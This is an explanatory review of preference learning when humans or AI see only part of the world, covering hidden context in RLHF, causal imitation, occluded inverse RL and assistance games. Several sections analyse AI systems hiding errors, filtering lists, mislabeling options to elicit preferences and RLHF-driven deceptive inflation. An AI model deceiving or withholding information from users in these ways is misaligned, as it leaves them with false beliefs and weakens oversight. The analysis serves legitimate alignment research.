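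Gaze has some causal effect on choices, and doesn't only reflect which line a person is already inclined to choose. Tavares and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 20 people, by manipulating viewing time. They removed the lines only after a person had looked at one for at least 800 milliseconds and the other for at least 200, and this also biased choices.

Xing concludes that response time can distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the evaluator has failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't establish this, because both lines were in plain view and none of the large gaps was hidden. The conclusion also faces a theoretical objection from the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of response times in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that the speed of this build-up is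 often modelled as a person's sensitivity multiplied by the difference in value. A large difference that the person barely perceives then produces the same slow, evenly split choices as a small difference that the person perceives well. Response times can still be useful for other purposes, such as estimating the average preference of raters who disagree, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) do in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

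Response times have so far been a poor guide to preference strength in real language-model data. Kaufmann and colleagues examined comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, using agreement among annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. Within each annotator's work, response time had a typical correlation of −0.08 with agreement and +0.47 with text length. A reward model trained with response times did no better on an outside benchmark than one trained with random numbers in their place. The annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured the signal in their response times.

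Records of what someone read are more direct evidence of what they overlooked. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the later part of a response, especially when they reject it. If a record showed that the user never scrolled to line 3,000, a developer would know that her vote was not a judgment of the error there. Disagreement between annotators would be a less reliable sign of skipped text, since people who all skip the same passage can still agree. The study found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

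A record of what an evaluator read cannot show whether she understood it. Caplin recommends data that pair people's choices with the true state of the world, so that an analyst can measure how strongly the choices respond to it. A developer could collect such data by planting errors of known severity on line 3,000 of some logs. If an error of severity 15 shifts the log-odds of her choice by only 0.15, the multiplier for that line is 0.01. The developer can apply that multiplier to real errors there if they are about as hard to notice as the planted ones.

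## When the AI sees less than the human does

A driver can get to work by route A or route B. Route B is faster but crosses a bridge that is closed on 30% of days. She checks the bridge before leaving and takes A only when it is closed. An AI that records her routes but doesn't know about the closures sees her take B on 70% of days. Using the standard formula with β = 1, it calculates ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and infers a mild general preference for B.

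Her preference is strong on both kinds of day. Suppose B is worth 5 more to her than A when the bridge is open and 5 less when it is closed. She would then take the worse route less than once in 100 trips, so B's share would stay close to 70%, even if she cared ten times as much. The 0.85 therefore depends almost entirely on how often the bridge closes and hardly at all on how strong her preference is.

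In the backup example, the AI confused the user's beliefs with her values because it knew more than she did. Here the AI goes wrong because it knows less than the driver, whose beliefs are correct. Suppose cheaper parking makes route A worth 1 more than before. The AI calculates that A is now better by 0.15 and recommends it every day, although B is still better by 4 whenever the bridge is open.

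The AI can also rank A and B in the wrong order. Suppose B were worse for her than A by 20, instead of 5, when the bridge is closed. On average, B would then be worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 compared with A, so an AI with no information about closures should always recommend A. But her choices would look almost the same as before, so the AI would keep recommending B.

### Votes pooled over hidden circumstances

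*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The closure is one example, and the raters' identities are another when a developer pools votes from many people without recording who cast them.

They prove that standard preference learning then ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. With only two options, the Borda winner is the one that gets more votes.

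Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group, and the information has a value of −1 to each of them and 20 to each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of users prefer answers without it.

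No algorithm can fix this in general using the same votes. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, each person always votes for the option that is better in their own circumstances, so the votes show how many people prefer each option but not how much they care. If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the votes would be the same, but its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right.

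The Borda ranking does match average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, under mild conditions on that noise. A closed bridge violates this condition because it affects only route B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even if the majority favours the option with the higher average value in every pair, the Borda ranking can still be wrong, as it was in Xing's example of uneven attention.

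Their method, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. When trained on both kinds of votes, one version attributed 47% of the variation in value to hidden context, compared with 11% when trained only on the helpfulness votes and 23% when trained only on the harmlessness votes.

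The estimated ranges also allowed more cautious scoring. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, preferred it 13% of the time and was only 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Without the cautious scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so estimating the ranges was not enough by itself.

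The method would not solve the bridge problem. If it describes each route's value by a mean and a spread, a 70% share for B shows only that the difference in means is about half the combined spread. A difference of 1 with a spread of 1.9 fits as well as a difference of 10 with a spread of 19. Comparisons with other routes could narrow the possibilities, but the method still couldn't identify which kind of day each one was.

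### Copying someone who sees more

Copying the driver without working out what she wants would not avoid the problem. An AI that chose B at random on 70% of days would match how often she takes each route, but it would take the right route only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always took B.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver has to choose 1 if the traffic variable and the tail light match, and 0 if they don't. She always chooses correctly and scores 1. The two match half the time, whatever the traffic variable is, so a perfect copy of her recorded behaviour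 that can't see the tail light acts at random and scores 0.5. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) mentions a similar gap for self-driving cars that rely on cameras or lidar, since human drivers also hear horns and screeching tyres.

Zhang and colleagues work out when copying succeeds. The imitator needs to see a set of variables that, once known, leave no connection between the driver's action and the outcome except the effect of the action itself. It can then match her results by taking each action as often as she does given those variables. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both what the driver does and how well that turns out. Copying her from the traffic data would work if the unseen variable affected only what she did, for example if she chose between equally good lanes according to a song on the radio.

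The condition is both necessary and sufficient if the AI knows only which variables affect which. Someone has to supply that knowledge, since recordings can't reveal the role of a variable nobody recorded. If the AI also knows the actual probabilities, it can sometimes imitate the expert even when the condition fails. When all of the action's effects pass through a visible variable, the AI can look for a policy that gives that variable the same distribution as the expert's policy does. This wouldn't help in the bridge example, because an AI that doesn't know about closures can't arrive on time every day as the driver does.

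Using more of the available data can make copying worse. Zhang and colleagues added data on the braking of a car on the left, which depended on the same tail light and on the weather. The weather also affected the outcome, but the driver being copied did not respond to it. An imitator that used only the front car's speed matched the driver's results almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002 between the two outcome distributions. When an imitator also used the left-hand car's braking, the distance was 0.29. It treated that braking as a clue to the tail light, so its actions depended on the weather.

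These results concern a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for tasks with several decisions in a row.

### Filling in what happened out of view

Sometimes part of the behaviour itself is hidden. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014), a robot in a side room watched two others patrol a corridor, then tried to reach a goal without either of them spotting it. It inferred the patrollers' rewards using only the part of the patrol it could see, which leaves more rewards consistent with the data than a full view would. In tests with real robots, it could see about 10% of the area, and its success rate rose to about 60% as it watched for longer.

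Here too, a wider view could reduce accuracy. The patrolling robots had to manoeuvre round each other when they met. In simulations, a learner that didn't model these meetings treated the manoeuvres as part of each robot's ordinary patrol, so it became less accurate as more of the area came into view. With a full view it did no better than with 10%.

A learner that knows what might be happening out of view can use visible clues to infer what it can't see. In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues recorded people sorting hard balls and soft clay balls into two bins by colour. Cameras and motion sensors showed where each ball went, but not how firmly the person gripped it. A robot arm then had to learn the task from one person's run of 24 balls.

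The learner alternated between two steps. It used its current guess at the reward to estimate the probability that each grip was gentle, then refitted the reward as if those estimates were observations. The main clue was how long each grip took, because gentle grips were slower on average.

| How the learner treated the grip | Balls damaged | Balls dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 11 | 1 |
| Fitted only visible behaviour, as in the patrol study | 5 | 3 |
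| Estimated it | 0 | 1 |
| Received it as data | 0 | 1 |

The arm that estimated the grip did as well as the one that received it as data, but it learned a different reward. The arm with full data gave almost equal weight to handling each of the two soft types gently, while the arm that estimated the grip gave one of them about 34 times as much weight as the other. Both rewards produced the right behaviour here, but the smaller weight might not have been enough if the arm had had to give up more to handle that type gently.

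Bogert and colleagues' learner also started with the information that there were two kinds of grip and that gentle handling might matter. An AI that had no information about bridge closures would have no such list of possibilities. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* addresses sensors that are noisy as well as blocked.

### Feedback that depends on a hidden mood

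A person's state of mind can also be hidden from the AI. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024) models a reader whose satisfaction with a chatbot depends on an internal state, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that the answer is making progress. The chatbot can observe the text so far but not this state, which depends on that text and on the reader's earlier internal states.

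This is easier to handle than the bridge, because the text that shaped the mood is on record. A chatbot can respond only to what it observes, so it can compare policies using only the average reward given the visible history. Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing the actual mood with its distribution given that history doesn't change the value of any policy that depends only on the visible history. The chatbot still has to learn those averages, and feedback can distort them. For instance, if approval levels off as satisfaction rises, the chatbot can't determine average satisfaction from average approval.

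Another difficulty is that the reward can depend on everything that came before. The paper's example is a combination lock that clicks only if every digit so far is right. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, and a learner that treats every sequence as unrelated may have to try them all. If every click is audible, a learner that listens for them can find one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts. Real feedback is more like a faint click, so the learner needs more attempts to detect it but can still progress one step at a time.

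Comparisons are harder to use than ratings of single answers. Kausik and colleagues count the losses from both options in each comparison, because a real user has to put up with both. They show that plugging comparisons directly into a method designed for ratings fails, because the average loss never shrinks to zero however long the learner runs, and they construct a conversion that works.

### Estimating the hidden state with an imperfect model

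Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that has to estimate the hidden state of the world, using a learned model of how the state changes at each step and how likely each observation is in each state. The learner predicts the new state from its previous belief, then updates that prediction on the new observation with Bayes' rule. It averages the reward features over the updated belief, adds up the averages along each trajectory, and finds the weights that best explain people's comparisons.

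An error in the AI's model can distort the weights it infers. Suppose someone compares the two routes using the same traffic report that the AI receives. The report shows light traffic, so the true probability of a closure is 0.1. Route B has one feature, equal to +1 if the bridge is open and −1 if it is closed, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the true weight is 5, the log-odds of preferring B are 4. But the AI's model puts the probability of a closure at 0.3, which makes the average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the AI infers a weight of 10 from the same log-odds.

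More comparisons would only make the AI more certain of the wrong weight. To correct the weight, the AI needs a better model of closures and traffic, and this method does not use the comparisons to improve that model.

Over a longer trajectory, the damage depends on how quickly old errors fade. Zolnouri and Cayci measure this with two overlaps, each between 0 and 1. The first, κ_P, compares where the world is likely to go next from any two states, and takes the smallest overlap. At 1, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, so an old mistake has no effect. The second, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. At 1, observations carry no information. The *mixing condition* is

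α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If it holds, the expected error in the belief never exceeds c / (1 − α), where c limits the error that the wrong model adds at each step. In a four-state example with overlaps of 0.71 and 0.32, α is 0.88, so the bound is a little over 8 times c.

Clearer observations make the condition harder to satisfy, because a clear signal changes the belief a lot, and a learner with the wrong model of the signal may change it in the wrong direction.

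If the bridge closed independently each day, κ_P would be 1 and yesterday's error wouldn't matter. But suppose a closed bridge has a 93% chance of staying closed the next day, so closures last about two weeks, and an open one has a 3% chance of closing. The bridge is closed 30% of the time, as before, but κ_P is now only 0.1. The condition then requires κ_Φ above 0.96, so the traffic reports must be almost useless.

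The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the beliefs may not go wrong even when it fails. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when states change slowly or almost deterministically. This seriously limits the guarantee, because many things people care about persist. For example, installed software normally stays installed from one step to the next.

### What more comparisons leave in place

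Their main theorem bounds the error in the learned weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has three terms:

√d / (ρ√N) + T × B × ε / √ζ + R × √ζ

The first is sampling error, where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and ρ measures how strongly choices respond to value. The second is model mismatch, where ε is the average error in the beliefs, T is the number of steps and B limits the size of the features. The third comes from *regularisation*, an adjustment of size ζ that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features. R limits the size of the weights.

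Only the first term shrinks as people make more comparisons. A larger ζ reduces the second term but increases the third. With the ζ that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, both of these terms are roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the mismatch always leaves an error, but the light-traffic example shows that it can.

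Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021) report a more encouraging result in *I2RL*, where performance keeps improving as the learner receives more partly hidden demonstrations. This doesn't contradict Zolnouri and Cayci, whose mismatch term describes what happens when the learner gathers more comparisons but keeps the same wrong model.

The bound also weakens rapidly for long tasks. The full version divides the mismatch term by ρ as well, and the theorem's value for ρ falls exponentially with the number of steps if the other limits stay the same. This value is about 0.1 for the ten-step trajectories in the paper's experiments, but would be about two in a billion for 100 steps. For long tasks, the theorem is more useful for identifying the sources of error than for predicting how large the error will be.

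Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately on synthetic data. In the first experiment, they ran a correct model and a slightly wrong one on the same histories, with 20 hidden states and 25 steps. The difference between the two beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger when α was larger, and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the model.

The second experiment tested whether a learner could improve its model without seeing the hidden states. After 20 rounds of fitting to 80,000 trajectories, the typical error fell to 42% of its starting value. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers selected five models that passed their stability checks and started the search near the right answer.

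The third experiment used between 10 and 50,000 generated comparisons, with belief errors of 0.05 to 0.30 added directly to the features. More comparisons reduced the error in the weights, and larger belief errors generally increased it. But the main measure of error includes ζ, which was set higher for larger belief errors, so the same mistake in the weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05. With ordinary distance, the broad pattern remained, but the curves for different belief errors crossed in places. The experiment is therefore better evidence that more comparisons reduce the error than of how much a given belief error increases it.

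The theorem and the third experiment also assume that people compare options using the correct beliefs given the same record the AI has. The driver who checks the bridge herself does not fit this assumption. Suppose the AI correctly believes that the bridge is closed on 30% of days and has no other clues. It calculates an average feature of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, divides the observed log-odds of 0.85 by it, and gets a weight of about 2.1 instead of 5. The estimate is wrong because the AI misjudges what she knew when she chose.

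An AI that knew she checks the bridge could infer her preference more accurately. If her preference has the same strength v in both directions, she takes B with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × sigmoid(v). With a mild preference of 1, she would take B 59% of the time, so the AI could usually tell from about a hundred trips that her preference is stronger than that. Measuring the strength precisely would take far more trips, because she would take B 69.0% of the time at a strength of 3.7 and 69.7% at a strength of 5. As in the food-cart experiment, the AI could also learn about the world from her choices. If she sets off on route A, the bridge is almost certainly closed.

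## Assistance games in which both sides see only part of the world

The driver knows whether the bridge is open, but the AI does not. Suppose the AI has a live traffic feed that she can't see, and controls her dashboard display. Each has information the other needs. The AI can affect what she learns by choosing what to display, and she can affect what it learns by choosing a route. Emmons and colleagues model such situations as *partially observable assistance games*.

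### The formal game

| Piece | Meaning | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that matters to the outcome | Whether the bridge is open, and the traffic on each route |
| Actions | What each player can do | She picks a route; the AI picks what to display |
| Transition rule | The chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How traffic changes during the trip |
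| Reward parameter θ | What the human wants | How much she minds delays compared with tolls |
| Reward function | One score for both players, based on the state, both actions and θ | The value of the trip to her |
| Observation rule | The chance of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | She sees the bridge and the display; the AI sees the traffic feed and her route |
| Starting distribution and discount | The chance of each initial state and θ, and the weight on later rewards | How often the bridge closes, and what drivers tend to want |

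As in other assistance games, only the human knows θ, which stays fixed throughout.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest expected return given the other player's policy. An *optimal policy pair* earns the highest expected return of any pair of policies in the game.

Each policy in an optimal pair is a best response to the other, but two best responses don't always make an optimal pair. For example, the driver might ignore the display while the AI puts nothing useful on it. Neither can do better by changing alone, although both would gain if they changed together. A game can also have several optimal pairs. A red light could mean "take route A" or "take route B", and either works if both players use the same code. The theory doesn't explain how they would settle on the same code.

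Finding an optimal pair of policies is extremely hard in general. A policy needs an action for every possible history of observations, and with two possible observations per step there are 1,024 histories after ten steps. The two policies also have to work together, although neither player knows which history the other has seen. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning problems of this kind are NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time. If the players shared all their observations, a single planner could choose for both, which is probably easier. These results describe worst cases, and some decisions, such as whether to show an error message, can be simple even when the software involved is complicated.

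### Why an optimal assistant reveals errors

RLHF is the case of this game in which the human's only action is to pick the better of two trajectories. The AI could follow the policy that maximises the reward estimated from her picks, but that policy is not necessarily part of an optimal pair of policies. When the user saw only logs, this policy led to deceptive inflation.

In Emmons and colleagues' version of the installer, logging is off by default. The assistant can try to install CUDA with logging off, or switch it on first. Either way, the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Skipping the experiment is worth 0.

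Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she skips it and the pair earns nothing. With a log, she runs it only after a success, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, which reveals its failures.

Here the assistant maximizes the true reward, not her approval. She also still has a decision to make after reading the log. If she didn't, a visible error would earn no more reward than a hidden one, and an optimal assistant would have no reason to prefer either.

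Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the AI's performance depends on the true reward instead of on feedback. This removes the incentive to seek approval by hiding failures, but an AI with exactly the same objective as the human can still have other incentives to hide things from her.

### What counts as interference

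Emmons and colleagues compare signals using an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who received the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state, using random numbers if necessary. For example, a full log is more informative than a copy without the error lines, because someone with the full log can delete those lines, but someone with only the copy can't reliably restore them. Many signals, such as a traffic report and a weather report, can't be ranked this way because neither can be produced from the other.

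An AI action is *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative signal whatever she did. This excludes cases where giving her more information would change the state or reduce the immediate reward. For example, an assistant that avoids printing a long NumPy log is not interfering if the user dislikes the extra output.

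The definition has some flaws, which Emmons and colleagues consider minor. It ignores what the human already knows, so failing to show her the same Linux version twice can count as interference. Replacing a useful new fact with the version number she already knows might not count, if no action would have shown her both. The definition also requires the comparison to hold for every human action, including those no sensible person would take.

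### Filtering a list to pass on knowledge

Free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision for a person deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues show by example that it can lower that value when she has an assistant, even one who shares her goals.

A user asks her computer to list the available versions of CUDA. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list. She then picks one, which is worth 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

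If every combination with at least one suitable version is equally likely, she succeeds about 53% of the time with the full list. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she succeeds every time. Each removal is interference, because the assistant could have shown the full list without penalty, and that list contained more information about availability. Every optimal pair in this game involves such removals, because the only policy without them is to show the full list every time, which gives her no information about compatibility. She benefits from the filter even if she doesn't know about it, because she can treat the result as an ordinary list of available versions.

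The assistant hides versions only because it knows something she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that if her observations always reveal everything the AI has observed, there is an optimal pair without any interfering actions. In the proof, they replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative and have the human discard the extra information herself, so she acts as before and the pair earns the same return. This wouldn't work for the version list, because she doesn't know which versions to cross off.

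The simplest solution is to let the assistant tell her to install version 12. If the AI can send messages without penalty, and those messages can convey everything it has observed, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI takes no interfering actions.

### Single actions and whole policies

If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, then when it removes version 13, she can infer that she can use every version left on the list. She could not have learned this from the full list. If she doesn't know why the assistant removed version 13, the removal looks like a loss of information, because the assistant might remove versions at random or always remove the same one.

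Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the AI could behave differently with the same effects but give a more informative signal to a human who knows the policy. The filter interferes under the definition for actions but not under the one for policies.

In another of their examples, a display shows a random negative number when it is cold and a random positive number when it is warm. The AI can overwrite the number. Always writing "12" would destroy the only information on the display, so each act of overwriting is interference by the first definition. But if the AI always writes a good estimate of the temperature, a person who knows this learns more than she did from the random number.

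At least one optimal pair contains no policy that interferes in this second sense. Among the policies that could belong to an optimal pair, the proof selects the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average. If another policy had the same effects but was more informative, she could discard the extra information as before, so that policy would also belong to an optimal pair. But it would leave her less uncertain than the selected policy, which contradicts how that policy was chosen.

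The value of information is therefore never negative for two players who cooperate perfectly. Some optimal pairs may still involve interference, and the theorem assumes that the human also plays optimally. The second definition can also be stricter than the first. If an AI knows that a door is locked, it could show the human this by visibly trying the handle, which would change nothing else. An AI that leaves the handle alone is interfering under the second definition, though few people would call that interference.

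### A false choice used as a question

The human may also have information that the AI needs. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user picks one of two computers on a cluster to run a job. The cluster's computers are built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type of processor and only a little about the brand. The AI doesn't know her preferences but will later have to choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for her.

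Suppose both computers on offer today are CPU machines. Getting her preferred brand is worth 1, and getting her preferred type later is worth 10. If the AI shows her the real options, she takes her preferred brand and earns 1. Her choice gives the AI no evidence about whether she prefers GPU or CPU machines, so if both preferences are equally likely, it later chooses the right type half the time. The expected total is 1 + 5 = 6.

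The AI could instead label one of the machines as a GPU computer. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, and the AI gets the later decision right. She has only a 50% chance of getting her preferred brand today, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

An honest pair of players could do equally well with a code in which she takes the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. But she would have to agree on the code with the AI in advance and give up her preferred brand to use it. If she picks the option she likes best, every optimal pair involves interference, at the level of policies as well as actions. Letting the AI send her messages doesn't help, because she still can't reply.

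If both players can send messages without penalty, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI hides nothing, and the human chooses what she likes best and takes what she sees at face value. For example, she would tell the AI that she prefers GPUs.

Emmons and colleagues defend the example by pointing out that an AI with many decisions to make can't ask about each one. But this is a weak argument for the false choice, which also requires her to make a decision and gives her the wrong brand half the time. Asking her once about GPUs would usually be better for her.

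### Communication in practice

These theorems assume that messages are free and that the recipient understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect that both assumptions will sometimes fail, so they think interference will matter even for assistants that can send text.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) suggests that an assistant can often misjudge what a user wants even when it can ask questions. Fifty people played the assistant and could question a user, simulated by a language model, for up to 15 turns about a product the user wanted. They then ranked 15 items and put the right one first in 48% of sessions, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that goals are hard to infer from conversation partly because users with the same goal may word their requests very differently.

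Messages also take time to write and read. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) accounts for this by training an assistant with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. Under such a penalty, an optimal assistant might shorten the version list without explaining why.

A message also has to change the recipient's mind. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors detect a broken bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a bracket is broken, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead.

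The robot can ask for a review, which lowers the payoff by 100. If she knows that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from a request that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. If she thinks the request is routine, she still expects the grab to be worth 49 and approves it. The robot then has no reason to ask, and the shelf collapses. Requests are therefore useful only if she knows the robot's policy for making them.

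### Simplifying a decision for someone who makes mistakes

Even when neither player has private information, the AI may have a reason to hide something if the human makes mistakes. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user must run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the right flag. With the summary, she knows the right flag is worth 4 on average.

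If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the results are:

| What she sees | Difference in value | How often she picks the wrong flag | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Manual, average of the two | – | 13.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary does better because it hides the cases in which the difference is small. Communication doesn't solve the problem, since neither player has private information to share. The theorem about whole policies doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the human plays optimally.

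The result depends on how reliably she chooses. At β = 0.1, the manual is worth 2.60 to her and the summary 2.39, because someone who chooses almost at random benefits from seeing when a lot is at stake. The summary becomes better when β rises above about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that full information is at least as good for any chooser who is close enough to random. They also prove that for every positive β, some game favours interference, since multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing β.

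This is the weakest of the three reasons for interference. In the example, the advantage of the summary is at most about 0.09 out of a possible 4 for any β. Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. It relies only on people making more mistakes when two options are close in value. A user who has just read that one flag is worth 1 and the other nothing would surely pick the wrong one less than 27% of the time. A model of limited attention like Xing's would better support the intuition about long manuals.

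### How much to hide

Filtering can also remove information that only the human could have used. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. Only the human can see the first quality, and only the AI might see the second. The AI hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by the quality she sees, with Boltzmann errors. The AI's best strategy is to hide the products that score lowest on the second quality, counting any score it can't see as 0.5.

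The experiments used 30,000 trials per setting. In one set, the AI saw its quality for two products while β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice itself. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. In another set, the AI saw its quality for between zero and five products. Each additional hidden product lowered the payoff when the AI had no private information, but the best number to hide grew as the AI had more.

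The payoffs are easy to calculate exactly for a human who always picks the product with the highest quality she can see.

| Products hidden | AI sees none of its qualities | AI sees two | AI sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An AI that sees two of a product's qualities gains only 0.02 by hiding the right number of products, and loses 0.12 by hiding four. Even when it sees all five qualities, hiding four products is no better than hiding none. If it could tell the human all five numbers and she added them to her own, she would get 1.48 on average, more than she would get with any amount of hiding.

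### When hiding information helps the human

Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, because in each of their examples the AI interferes to benefit the human. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but two of those assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice.

One assumption of the theorems is that the AI shares the human's goals. An assistant promoting a particular vendor could also shorten the version list, and the user could not tell the two cases apart. Although the theorems show that a perfectly aligned AI might hide information, they do not show that an AI that hides information is likely to be aligned, and RLHF gives an AI other reasons to hide it.

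The other is that the human knows the AI's policy. If she knows the policy and the rules of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs even when the AI interferes, because she can treat the AI's filtering as part of the process that produces her observations. She can also do this if she has calibrated probabilities over the AI's possible policies. If the AI's policy changes between games, she needs to know its first policy and the rule by which it changes. Under these conditions, interference can leave her more uncertain but not systematically wrong, so Emmons and colleagues don't call it deception.

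A user who doesn't know about the filter still picks a good version of CUDA, but she will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable. This does no harm until she relies on that belief for something else. She might tell a colleague that version 13 isn't out yet, or decide against replacing her other software because no newer version seems to exist.

Filtering can also mislead the AI. If it forgets what it removed, it may take her choice of version 12 as evidence that she prefers it to version 13, which she never saw.

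Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and shows a human only a few. They study how much it matters whether the human understands how the algorithm chooses those features. A *sophisticated* human does, and so learns from which features are shown as well as from their values, while a *naive* human learns only from the values. Both share the algorithm's goals.

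Suppose a case has two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of the two numbers. It could show the first when the sum is odd and the second when the sum is even. A sophisticated reader can then always work out both. If she sees that the first number is 1, she knows the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. A naive reader shown the first number would guess 4.5 for the second. Her average squared error under this rule is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second number.

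So a filter can be perfect for readers who understand it and terrible for those who don't. Filters for sophisticated readers can also be much harder to design. Finding the best one is NP-hard even if the algorithm shows only one feature, whereas a computer can find the best one for naive readers in polynomial time if the number of features shown has a fixed limit. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

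They tested this approach on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's features and market value. They scaled the error so that it was 1 when the reader saw nothing.

| What the reader saw | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 features other than the value | 0.236 |
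| As many features as helped, typically 25 | 0.132 |

Ten well-chosen features gave the reader a better estimate of a home's value than all 43 did. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly relevant features can push her estimate in the wrong direction. But the algorithm could avoid these features only because it knew each home's recorded value, which she never saw, and picked features that moved her estimate towards it. As with the version list, the selection passed private knowledge to the reader. Choosing features this way requires knowing the value, and an algorithm that knows it could often just tell her.

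### Algorithms and what they assume each side sees

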